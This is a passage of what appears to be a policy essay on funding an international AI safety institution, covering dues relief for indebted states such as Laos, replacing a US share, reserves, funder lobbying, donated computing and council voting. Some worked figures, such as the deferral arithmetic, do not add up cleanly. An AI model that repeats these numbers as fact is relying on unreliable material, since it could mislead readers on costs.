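The institution could pay in stages, as the Multilateral Fund does. The first payment would cover recruitment and equipment, and later ones would depend on the office reporting AI failures and checking test results. If the office had its staff but sent no reports, the government would have to explain why. If the staff had left for better-paid jobs abroad, higher salaries or borrowed evaluators would help more than a penalty.

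### A middle-income state in a debt crisis

The easiest form of relief is an automatic waiver for states on the UN list of least developed countries, but a state can leave the list while it is still in financial trouble. Laos has done so, and such a waiver would no longer cover it. Its national income averaged $2,503 per person in 2020–2022, well above the $1,306 it needed to leave the list, according to The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries*. But in 2025 its public debt was 87 per cent of its gross domestic product, and interest took 16 per cent of government spending, compared with 10 per cent for health and education combined.

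Deferral suits such a state if the crisis is likely to end. Suppose a larger middle-income state has a 0.2 per cent share and owes $400,000 a year. During a two-year crisis it pays $80,000 a year and defers the rest, building up a debt of $640,000. It then repays $160,000 a year for four years on top of its normal dues, for a total of $560,000 a year before interest. The institution has to cover the missing $320,000 in each crisis year, which is only 0.16 per cent of its budget.

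A waiver should protect a state's vote as long as the state keeps to its payment plan. The rules could offer these terms to any member whose foreign currency reserves fall below the cost of three months of imports, which would avoid a long argument about whether the crisis is real. If the state's reserves recovered and it still missed its payments, the usual penalty would apply.

This state already has evaluators, but it may lose them if it cuts their pay. A small temporary grant for salaries would be cheaper than rebuilding the team later. The state could also pay partly in kind by lending some of its evaluators' time, since a government that has run out of dollars can usually still pay staff in its own currency. If the institution would otherwise have spent $120,000 on that work, the state would need to defer only $200,000 that year.

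### A leading AI power that refuses

Deferral, aid and waivers are no use if the United States has the $44 million and the experts but does not want to pay.

The other countries can replace the American share. If they split the whole $200 million in proportion to their UN dues, their bills would rise by about 28 per cent, and the EU's members would pay about $57 million instead of $44.6 million. Some treaties already operate without American dues. The United States is not a party to the biodiversity convention, which adapts the UN scale to its own membership. Afghanistan's share rises from 0.005 per cent on the UN scale to 0.007 per cent under the convention, and its bill for 2025 was $916, according to the contribution table of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025).

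The others cannot buy access to American models so easily. A penalty would have to take away something that the United States cannot get elsewhere, and losing an assembly vote would probably not be enough. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, only parties could own or operate the kinds of AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The threat of losing access to those chips could persuade most countries to join, but not the United States, whose companies design the leading ones.

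Members could instead put pressure on the companies by requiring independent tests before anyone sells an advanced model in their markets. A developer that earned $20 billion a year there would hardly give up that revenue to avoid a $5 million testing fee, so it would pay and provide access even though its government had refused. But the American government could forbid the tests or retaliate with tariffs, and the requirement would not cover models that a company used only internally.

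If China had joined, the strongest reason for other governments to join might be access to information about its AI projects. Members would see the inspectors' findings on Chinese data centres, while a government that stayed outside would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

The institution should also make it cheap to rejoin, so that a returning member does not face a debt as large as the American one at UNESCO. It could stop billing members that formally withdraw, and readmit them once they pay one year's dues plus whatever they owed when they left. If they did not have to pay that earlier debt, members could easily escape arrears by withdrawing.

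### Two-year deadlines and fast-moving AI

AI companies can release several generations of models in two years, so a penalty as slow as the UN's might come too late to matter. Scher and colleagues propose much shorter deadlines for safety disputes. A government accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council ordered a special inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

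Applying similar deadlines to dues would be a mistake because parliaments usually approve budgets once a year, so a 90-day limit would punish many governments that always pay, but late. An institution needs to respond within days when a member refuses to admit inspectors, but it can wait a year for an unpaid bill, as the shipping organisation does, if it has enough cash to keep working.

A reserve of $44 million would cover the largest contributor's payments for one year. Members would take more than four years to build it up by paying 5 per cent extra, so they would need to pay most of it at the start. The institution might also need to spend more at short notice when a new danger appeared. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change certain safety limits immediately, and the change could stand for 30 days before the Council had to approve it. The same rule could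 apply to emergency spending from the reserve.

### Pressure from the people who pay

Pooling fees makes it harder for a company to influence its own evaluator, but a few large developers would still provide much of the money. If five companies paid equally into a $60 million fund, each would contribute $12 million, and they could lobby together for lower fees or weaker tests.

Kalkar and colleagues propose compulsory payments, a budget approved by a publicly accountable body, and published annual audits of the fund. This would not stop lobbying, but a company could no longer threaten to stop paying when it disliked a result. They contrast their proposal with the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues also warn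 that disagreements over publishing results already threaten the independence of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to place inside their companies.

Governments can put pressure on evaluators too. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council members that pay for the technical body also appoint its head and can veto its decisions. The United States and China would have some protection against each other, because both would receive all the inspectors' information and run their own checks. Other countries would have much less protection, so they would need at least a summary of the findings.

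### Dependence on donated computing

A laboratory that builds its tests around one company's donated computing may be unable to continue if the company stops donating, and may hesitate to criticise the company. Dennis and colleagues raise a similar concern about countries that rely on foreign AI systems and have little influence over how companies develop them.

Refusing all gifts of computing would be expensive. Suppose the institution needs $40 million worth of computing a year and limits any one donor to a quarter of it. It can then accept $10 million worth from a chip company and, if the gift ends, use its reserve to buy the same amount for a year. The donor should commit to a fixed term and give notice before stopping, and the institution should make sure its software runs on other suppliers' machines.

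Poor countries would find it harder to switch suppliers, because they may have no other access to computing. Donors could give them computing credits to spend with any of several suppliers instead of time on one company's machines. This would make them less dependent on any one cloud company, though most of those companies would still buy their chips from the same few firms.

### A small club with worldwide rules

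Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would set limits that they want every other country to accept. The Council could invite other parties to join its debates, but they would have no vote unless the Council made them members. Many countries would suspect the United States and China of using safety rules to protect their lead.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the two leading powers, and that a small Council, which they expect to grow, can change the rules quickly. This is a good argument for giving the two powers a large role in urgent technical decisions, but it gives other governments little reason to trust them.

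The institution could let a small council order inspections and change technical limits, while an assembly of all members approved the budget and the contribution scale. Curl suggests separating votes from payments, as CERN does by giving each member one vote. To stop the majority from raising the main payers' bills, the assembly could require separate majorities of large and small contributors, much as the Multilateral Fund does with donors and recipients.

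Cost is a poor reason to leave out the poorest countries. Bringing two delegates from each of the 43 countries to two meetings a year, at $5,000 per delegate per trip, would cost $860,000, and excusing their dues would cost about the same. Together these come to less than 1 per cent of the budget.
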